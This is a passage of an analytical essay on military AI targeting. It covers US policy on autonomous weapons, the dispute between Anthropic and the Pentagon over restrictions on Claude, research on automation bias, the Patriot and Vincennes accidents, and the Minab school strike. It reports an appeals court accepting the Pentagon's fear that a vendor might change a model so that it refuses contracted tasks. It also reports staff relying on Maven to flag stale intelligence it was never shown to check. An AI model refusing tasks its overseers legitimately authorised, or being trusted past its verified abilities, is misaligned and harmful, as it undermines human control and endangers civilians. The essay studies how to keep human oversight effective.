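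Other rules do apply to the software's users, including the law of war, rules of engagement and the legal duty to verify targets. The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo. The tenets have weak force. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, pointed out that they are in a memo and not in a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

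The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the rest of the department about the tenets had filled only three of its ten positions by February, and KJZZ reports that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the others.

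### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that promised an "AI-first" force and faster deployment of new models. According to Lawfare, Hegseth described "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" as a core part of what the department means by responsible AI. That phrase covers accuracy and security but not human judgment. The strategy also called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, which prevent a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows.

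In April the Joint Chiefs approved a new edition of their targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop," with people initiating actions. It then envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," which would be a move from human approval to human supervision. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems."

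The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorize any weapon. An autonomous weapon outside the defensive exemptions would still need senior approval under the 2023 directive. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though it doesn't supply them. The new edition adds material on reducing civilian harm. The public can't check how it balances these parts because the latest edition available to them is from 2018.

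A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Aegis unless the official was excluding systems that follow rules written by their crews. Because the claim is about the present, it doesn't conflict with the doctrine's account of what might come later.

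The larger change came on June 5, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as an order to the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Gallego's office (2026) quotes its aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

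Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected that 90 days might be too short to work out how the changes would affect the risk of killing American troops, allies or local civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians near an American base, so that the host country closes the base or its airspace. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision support systems as well as by weapons. A good answer would have to address the gap that leaves Maven outside the current text.

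The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. By early December no replacement had been publicly reported, so the 2023 text remained the latest published version. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the public did not learn of the April doctrine until two months later. Demand for a faster process is growing. In September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, KJZZ reports.

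### What Congress may add

Congress could write some of these rules into law through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. No final act existed as of December 3, 2026, so any account of its AI rules has to rely on the House and Senate drafts. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Senate leaders wanted to combine the defense bill with one to keep the government open after December 11. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought the defense bill was ready to pass.

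The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft is more detailed. It covers human supervision of autonomous weapons, the ability to terminate their engagements, records of their use and a repository of incidents. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it would prevent humans from being removed from the kill chain. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the administration's conduct over the Iran war.

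A second provision in the draft from Kelly, written with Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. This matters for human judgment because an analyst who rarely identifies targets without software may lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the rest of the draft largely supports the Pentagon's plans for generative AI and software agents.

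The same article calls the House version "sparer." The House passed it 219 to 206 on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a program to track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The committee version also included a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

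The House's incident program would cover more than Directive 3000.09 does, because it would apply to AI systems throughout the Pentagon, including software that recommends targets. But a reporting program works after something has gone wrong, and it would not give anyone the power to stop an attack. The Senate's language on supervision and termination is meant to provide that power. Negotiators could adopt both provisions, which would work well together.

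Three other senators, all Democrats, wanted stricter rules. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed requiring a high-ranking Pentagon official to approve any "high-consequence action" by AI, including the use of fully autonomous weapons, and Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin offered similar bills, Gizmodo reports. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so proposals that this year's act leaves out may return.

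### Whether a vendor may set limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over who decides what military AI may do. According to Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. That September, months before the new AI strategy, the Pentagon insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that on March 4, 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which kept defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

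The Pentagon holds that the state decides which lawful missions its forces carry out, and that a supplier able to restrict its software can endanger those missions. A federal appeals court accepted the second point. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused tasks the contract allowed, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Under a decision boundary, a named officer can change a permission during an operation. But no officer can change a restriction the vendor has trained into the model, and the staff may discover it only when the model refuses a task.

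Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that operational decisions belong to the military. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he argues that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use and do not interfere with those decisions. He also argues that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also says the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

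Whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular weapon is a factual question, and the 2023 directive already requires the Pentagon to test for this before fielding the weapon. If both sides trusted that process, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would matter much less. Anthropic knows more about how its model fails, but the Pentagon knows more about the mission and answers to elected officials. "Any lawful use" terms leave the decision entirely to the Pentagon while it is rewriting its own standard. That strengthens the argument for an outside limit, though Congress has a better claim to set one than a company does.

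Neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have prevented Claude's reported use for decision support in the Iran war. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover decision-support software, and neither does the directive. The public argument has mostly been about autonomous weapons, but both Anthropic and the Pentagon were willing to allow the kind of use reported in the war.

The courts have so far split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. ETV Bharat reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work,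 while other federal agencies remain free to use it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach any government contractor (petition quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

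## When human review is a real check

The Pentagon's weapons directive does not specify how carefully a person must review a strike before approving it. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain a force may use AI. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

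### What makes a review effective

A review is effective if the reviewer has a good chance of catching a wrong output and stopping it. To do that, the reviewer needs time, independent information, competence, and the freedom to refuse without penalty.

In the case of the missile launcher parked beside the warehouses, the analyst needs enough time to open the video and see when the drone recorded it. Independent information is evidence that did not come from the model, such as a radar track or a call to a nearby unit. The same image with a yellow box drawn on it doesn't count as independent. A competent analyst can tell a launcher from a truck and knows the conditions in which the model tends to fail. Freedom to refuse means that a rejection stops the strike and doesn't damage the analyst's career.

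In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Intentions matter because an analyst who only wants to clear the queue can still approve everything, even with plenty of time and information. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options," such as a stop button that doesn't work or the option to object in a workplace that ignores objections.

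People without a real choice may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the drone's crash. That is a problem for a legal system that relies on the commander's sense of responsibility.

Without these conditions, approval only confirms that the machine has produced an answer. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations center. Talbert also describes a problem that careful review can't solve. If the software finds five candidate buildings and shows the commander only one, the commander can reject that building but can't choose among the other four. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing targets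 or explanations, even if that takes longer.

### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers a force needs equals the number of recommendations per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. At the Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, ten-minute reviews would require about 167 people. The cell of 20 would have only 72 seconds for each decision.

Both figures are based on recommendations arriving evenly and reviewers taking no breaks. If reviewers are busy 80 percent of the time, which leaves some slack for bursts, the force needs about 210 people on duty and more than 600 to cover three shifts.

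Actual campaigns have been much slower. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, three reviewers on duty could have given each target ten minutes. The software may have recommended many more targets than the force struck, but even at ten recommendations for each one struck, 24 reviewers on duty would have been enough. A staff shortage would therefore be a weak excuse for careless review in that war, except during the busiest hours.

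A force that does reach 1,000 recommendations an hour has to choose between checking all of them quickly and checking some of them properly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are wrong and the cell has 20 reviewers.

| Method | Time per review | Outputs reviewed each hour | Wrong outputs that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 72 seconds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Review a random sample | 10 minutes | 120 | 2 or 3 |
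| Review the outputs most likely to be wrong, assuming the sorting finds 80 percent of errors | 10 minutes | 120 | 16 |

Random sampling gives a good estimate of how often the system is wrong, but it does not protect the people near the 880 targets left unreviewed. Sorting outputs for review, or triage, works far better if the software can identify which of its outputs are doubtful. If the model assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, reviewers won't see them. Sorting by consequences avoids this weakness. For example, a force could require a full review of every proposed strike near homes, whatever the model's confidence.

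Some of the 1,000 recommendations will be to dismiss a target. If only 100 are to strike, 17 reviewers can spend ten minutes on each, and the other three can check 18 of the dismissals. A wrong dismissal may let a launcher escape, which can also lead to deaths, but it doesn't cause a strike on a warehouse full of civilians.

Reviewers may not focus on the cases that most need checking unless someone tells them to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade wrongly.

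### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, a reviewer may give the machine's answer too much weight. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten airplanes as their own military's or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right.

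Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates also count people who sensibly took good advice, so they don't measure automation bias alone.

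A later study gives reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's view that the general public was a fair stand-in for military personnel on this task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

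The most useful comparison is between cadets and the public in the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the plane to know it. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the public. A good reviewer should give more weight to a tested adviser, provided the claim about testing is true.

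Military training may not have caused the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI to begin with and answered three years after the public did. The 8.3 percent also excludes cases in which a cadet misidentified the plane and the AI then gave the same wrong answer. The study did not count these cases as automation bias because the cadet had no differing answer to switch to. Such errors are dangerous because human review would not stop them in a real strike.

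Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overestimate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence in its favor. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The cadets had 516 such rounds, and since the researchers randomized the advice, about 260 should have had correct advice. They counted 229 of those as rejections. But cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, so in most of these cases they had probably given the correct answer already and had no reason to change it.

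In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts on a task from their own work by asking them to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

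In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. The rate was the same with and without the countdown. But in those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. They also relied on the AI more under time pressure. Each average comes from only 19 cases, and some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice.

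Across all the images, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 to 12.2 points under time pressure and from 13.6 to 11.7 without time pressure, so removing it would not have helped. More experienced experts relied on it less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review was independent.

These percentages can't be used to forecast how a targeting cell would perform. Participants in the airplane survey completed only ten rounds, with no lives at stake and no commander pressing them for a decision. Half the advice was wrong, which would be an extraordinary failure rate for a system in service. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate, so rare mistakes may be harder to catch. The survey also made everyone answer before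 seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven often sees the yellow box before making a judgment.

Other differences favor the professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and found much weaker bias. Many of the studies that found the strongest bias used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

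The airplane survey could not test what happens when the software misses something and gives no advice. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with their head down, wearing a simple disguise. An analyst found the person by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that someone had left. A reviewer who saw only the system's detections would have had no record of the exit to check.

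### Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification

The US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. On March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado was a real-life version of the silent helicopter in the Gatehouse example. Its identification system had a fault its crew didn't know about, and its flight path matched the computer's rule for a missile.

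According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The classification rule was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

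A crew member could hold fire but had little else that a reviewer needs. The decision complied with the rules of engagement.

Commanders responded by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a "second look" before it fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But with the system in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor found no missile where the radar had reported one, so it homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18.

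John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned about this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if regulations count the "warm body" at the console as human control. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley considered unjustified because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

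The crews should have been more suspicious of Patriot's alarms. When real missiles are rare, a fair share of alarms can be false even if the system almost never misclassifies a plane. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Two false alarms in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but those two accounted for 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a share the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

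Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, almost certainly with success, and none caused damage. A crew that stopped to investigate every alarm might have let one through. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, including shots in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

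### The Vincennes crew misread correct data

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is evidence against the lesson that Patriot alone would suggest, which is to give people more control and teach them to distrust the computer. The Aegis system on USS Vincennes had largely correct data. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but the crew, whose ship was also fighting Iranian patrol boats, concluded that it was descending toward them at the speed of a fighter jet. The Navy's investigator concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

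Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by the computer, but that is only part of the explanation. An account on Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* describes a mix-up over track numbers. The captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number in the ship's system. By then the computer had moved the airliner to track 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. The captain was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. If this account is right, the crew believed a correct reading about the wrong plane, and the way Aegis handled track numbers contributed to the mistake.

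The atmosphere on board may have mattered as well. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser," partly for its technology and partly for its captain's aggressive handling. Junior sailors who doubt a target may find it harder to speak up on such a ship.

On the USS Vincennes, people made the decision, and they had information that should have stopped them. More human involvement is not always safer, because a reviewer can introduce errors as well as catch them. Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 identifications wrong. A reviewer corrects 16 of those, leaving 4, but also wrongly changes 3 percent of the 980 correct ones, which is about 29. The review raises the number of errors from 20 to about 33.

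The effect of the 29 new errors depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If the reviewer can only veto strikes, the errors are missed targets, which can still be disastrous if one was a missile heading for the ship. A reviewer who can also order strikes that the data don't support can attack something the software had correctly left alone and cause another shootdown like the Vincennes's. When there is time to check, a force can reduce this risk by requiring the sensor data and the human judgment to agree before it fires.

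### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to press reports, helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

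Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much confidence Israeli commanders required before approving a target. If they are right, responsibility moves from hurried analysts to the people who set that standard, but the standard may still have been too low.

If the original account is accurate, more time alone would not have fixed the review. An analyst could spend ten minutes confirming that someone is a man and still miss the most important error, which is that he is not a fighter.

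### Making review work

After the Patriot accidents, the Army Research Laboratory's team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Any serious remedy therefore includes practice on difficult, unfamiliar cases, since repeating a drill mainly teaches people to complete that drill.

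**Showing contrary evidence.** The screen could display the best reasons to doubt each recommendation beside it. For the launcher, these might be that the image is six hours old and that another sensor classified the object as a truck. On Vincennes, a prominent arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have helped. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that the technology that speeds up targeting should also strengthen oversight. Searching for contrary evidence would be a good way to do that. The evidence has to come from a different source, because a model that mistakes a truck for a launcher is unlikely to find good evidence against its own classification. More explanation isn't always better, since research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

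Talbert would hide the model's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, so that the score doesn't influence it. Where time allows, a force could also hide the recommendation, as the airplane experiment did. Talbert also points out that people will tend to approve a target if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike would slow approvals a little, though analysts under pressure may start pasting in the same sentence.

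If each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of wrong recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. Their mistakes are usually related, because both look at the same folder and the second knows that the first approved it. The second reviewer should therefore work from different evidence and not see the first decision. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, adding a second reviewer to each one raises the number of reviewers from 167 to about 333. A second review makes more sense for the small share of strikes with the highest expected harm, as the proposal in The Cove suggests.

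**Planted test cases.** Supervisors can mix recommendations they know to be wrong into the normal queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a cell of 20 reviewers catches 45 out of 50, its catch rate is probably between 78 and 97 percent. At ten minutes each, those 50 cases take about 25 minutes of each person's time. The planted cases also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when the real system is nearly always right. They have to look realistic, and the software must prevent any planted target from reaching a weapon, even if a reviewer approves it.

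This is the strongest of the four remedies because it measures whether reviewers catch errors, while the others only make it more likely that they will.

If tests show a model is wrong about 2 percent of the time, a cell that approves 1,000 recommendations in a row has almost certainly missed some errors. But a cell that rejects 20 of the 1,000 may have rejected correct recommendations and approved wrong ones. A target for rejections would make matters worse, since analysts could meet it by rejecting cases at random. Rejection rates are a useful warning sign, especially when they fall as the queue grows, but supervisors should read them alongside the results from planted cases.

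To find out whether analysts are free to refuse, a commander can check whether those who reject more targets receive worse evaluations or lose their place in the cell, and whether anyone overrules them without giving a reason. If reviewers with 72 seconds each miss most of the planted errors, the force should stop counting their approvals as reviews and either slow down or apply its rules for unreviewed outputs.

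## Checking that the facts behind a target are true and current

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and full freedom to refuse will approve a strike on the wrong building if the target folder describes the building wrongly. Target validation should catch this error. Under a US military manual described in Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016), a building is a valid target only if its function matters to the commander's objectives and attacking it would comply with the law of war.

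A building's function can change without its shape changing, so testing a model cannot replace checking the building itself. A vision model may correctly label a two-story block beside a military compound, and that label would pass a test of the model even if the block had become a school since anyone last looked.

### What the law requires

The duty to verify comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 defines a military objective by the circumstances at the time, so a barracks that has become a clinic is protected. If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a school, house or place of worship for military action, they must presume that it is not.

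The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty, but Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that these rules bind them anyway. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* likewise treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. It adds that the United States applies a good-faith qualifier, under which an honest and reasonable belief that a target is lawful is enough.

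In 2023 the Pentagon changed its policy on targets whose status is in doubt. Its 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Lieber Institute also quotes a warning in the pre-2023 manual that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. Under the 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Critics writing for the Lieber Institute objected that the presumption is stricter than the law requires.

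Neither the American presumption nor the treaty's offers much protection against a bad record. The American presumption ends once information indicates a military objective, and an old database entry counts as information. The treaty's presumption applies only if someone has a doubt, and a planner who never sees a new image has none. Only the duty to verify requires anyone to check whether the record is still correct.

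### Whether a force may cite lack of time

That duty extends only to what is "feasible," which Just Security reads as depending on the time and resources available and the conditions of the operation. The enemy sometimes determines how much time there is. In counterfire, artillery shoots back at the guns that are shelling it, and checking for longer can leave the gunners with worse information because the enemy guns move soon after firing. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* points out that a delay raises doubts about whether the target is still where the radar found it.

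In a planned opening attack, the attacker chooses when to strike, so the force can start checking targets earlier, assign more analysts or leave doubtful sites off the first day's list. The Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 revision affirmed that the law of war lets commanders act at "the speed of relevance" if they assess the available information in good faith. A commander could argue from this that speed is itself a military need, because a heavy first blow may stop the enemy from firing back. This is a serious argument for striking quickly, but a weak one for leaving targets unchecked when the force had those options. If "time available" meant whatever time the commander chose to leave, a commander could reduce the legal duty to check targets by ordering more strikes.

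Boothby similarly argues that the long military build-up before the war with Iran gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with great care. Boothby also warns against hindsight, so an inquiry should judge planners by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained.

### What someone has to confirm

To validate a target, staff first check that the building at the coordinates is the one described in the folder. They then have to establish how it is used now, including who goes in and out and what they do there.

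Each source needs a date and an origin. The date should be when someone took the photograph or heard the report. A record marked "reviewed last month" may rest on a ten-year-old image if the reviewer added nothing new. The origin shows whether sources are independent, since three reports that copy one database entry amount to one source.

Checking the no-strike list is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The main American targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). If the database lists a school as a barracks, a search for protected sites will probably miss it, and planners may take the empty result as a second confirmation that the site is a valid target.

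Finally, someone has to compare the site as it is now with how it looked when it was last checked. Software can do this pixel by pixel, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that analysts commonly request the comparison after they notice something odd. Someone who sees only today's image may not realize that a wall is new. It would make more sense to run the comparison on every fixed target.

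If these checks fail, a recommendation can be technically correct and still be disastrous. Suppose the record wrongly lists a building as a naval headquarters with no civilians inside. Software ranks it highly as a target, matches it to a missile with the right range and warhead, and estimates low civilian harm. Each calculation follows correctly from the record, and the missile lands where the staff aimed it.

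### The school at Minab

Something very close to this happened on the first day of the war with Iran, when a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of the base. By 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Reuters (2026) also found archived copies of the school's website.

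The American record stayed the same. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes but noted them in a tool that was not connected to MIDB. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody updated the database. In a letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

The imagery the targeting staff used was reportedly seven years old, and much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites like this one largely unverified. The targeting platform displayed alerts that old records needed rechecking, but senior commanders approved some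 of the flagged targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

The missiles hit on the morning of February 28, while classes were in session. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit that room. Just Security counts three strikes, while officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry describe two Tomahawk missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

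Casualty figures differ too. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The September account in the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. The use of 168 both as a count of children and as a total may explain part of the disagreement.

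A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. CENTCOM kept it, and by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review and that the delay came from failures going back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late November, and President Trump has said nobody may ever be able to say what happened.

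Atalay (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress the school stood on an active IRGC missile base. An active base next door would not make the school a lawful target. It would raise the question of Iran's own duty to keep civilians away from military sites. Boothby thinks Iran clearly breached that duty by having a school there, but Iran's breach would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

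In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence." Just Security more cautiously considers the strike a breach of the duty to verify, but thinks a mistake based on old data falls well short of intentionally attacking civilians. It sees dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge.

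**AI's part.** Officials involved in the inquiry say that the uncorrected record went into Maven with other potential targets and that the site came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. They apparently relied on it to do so, although nobody had established that it did.

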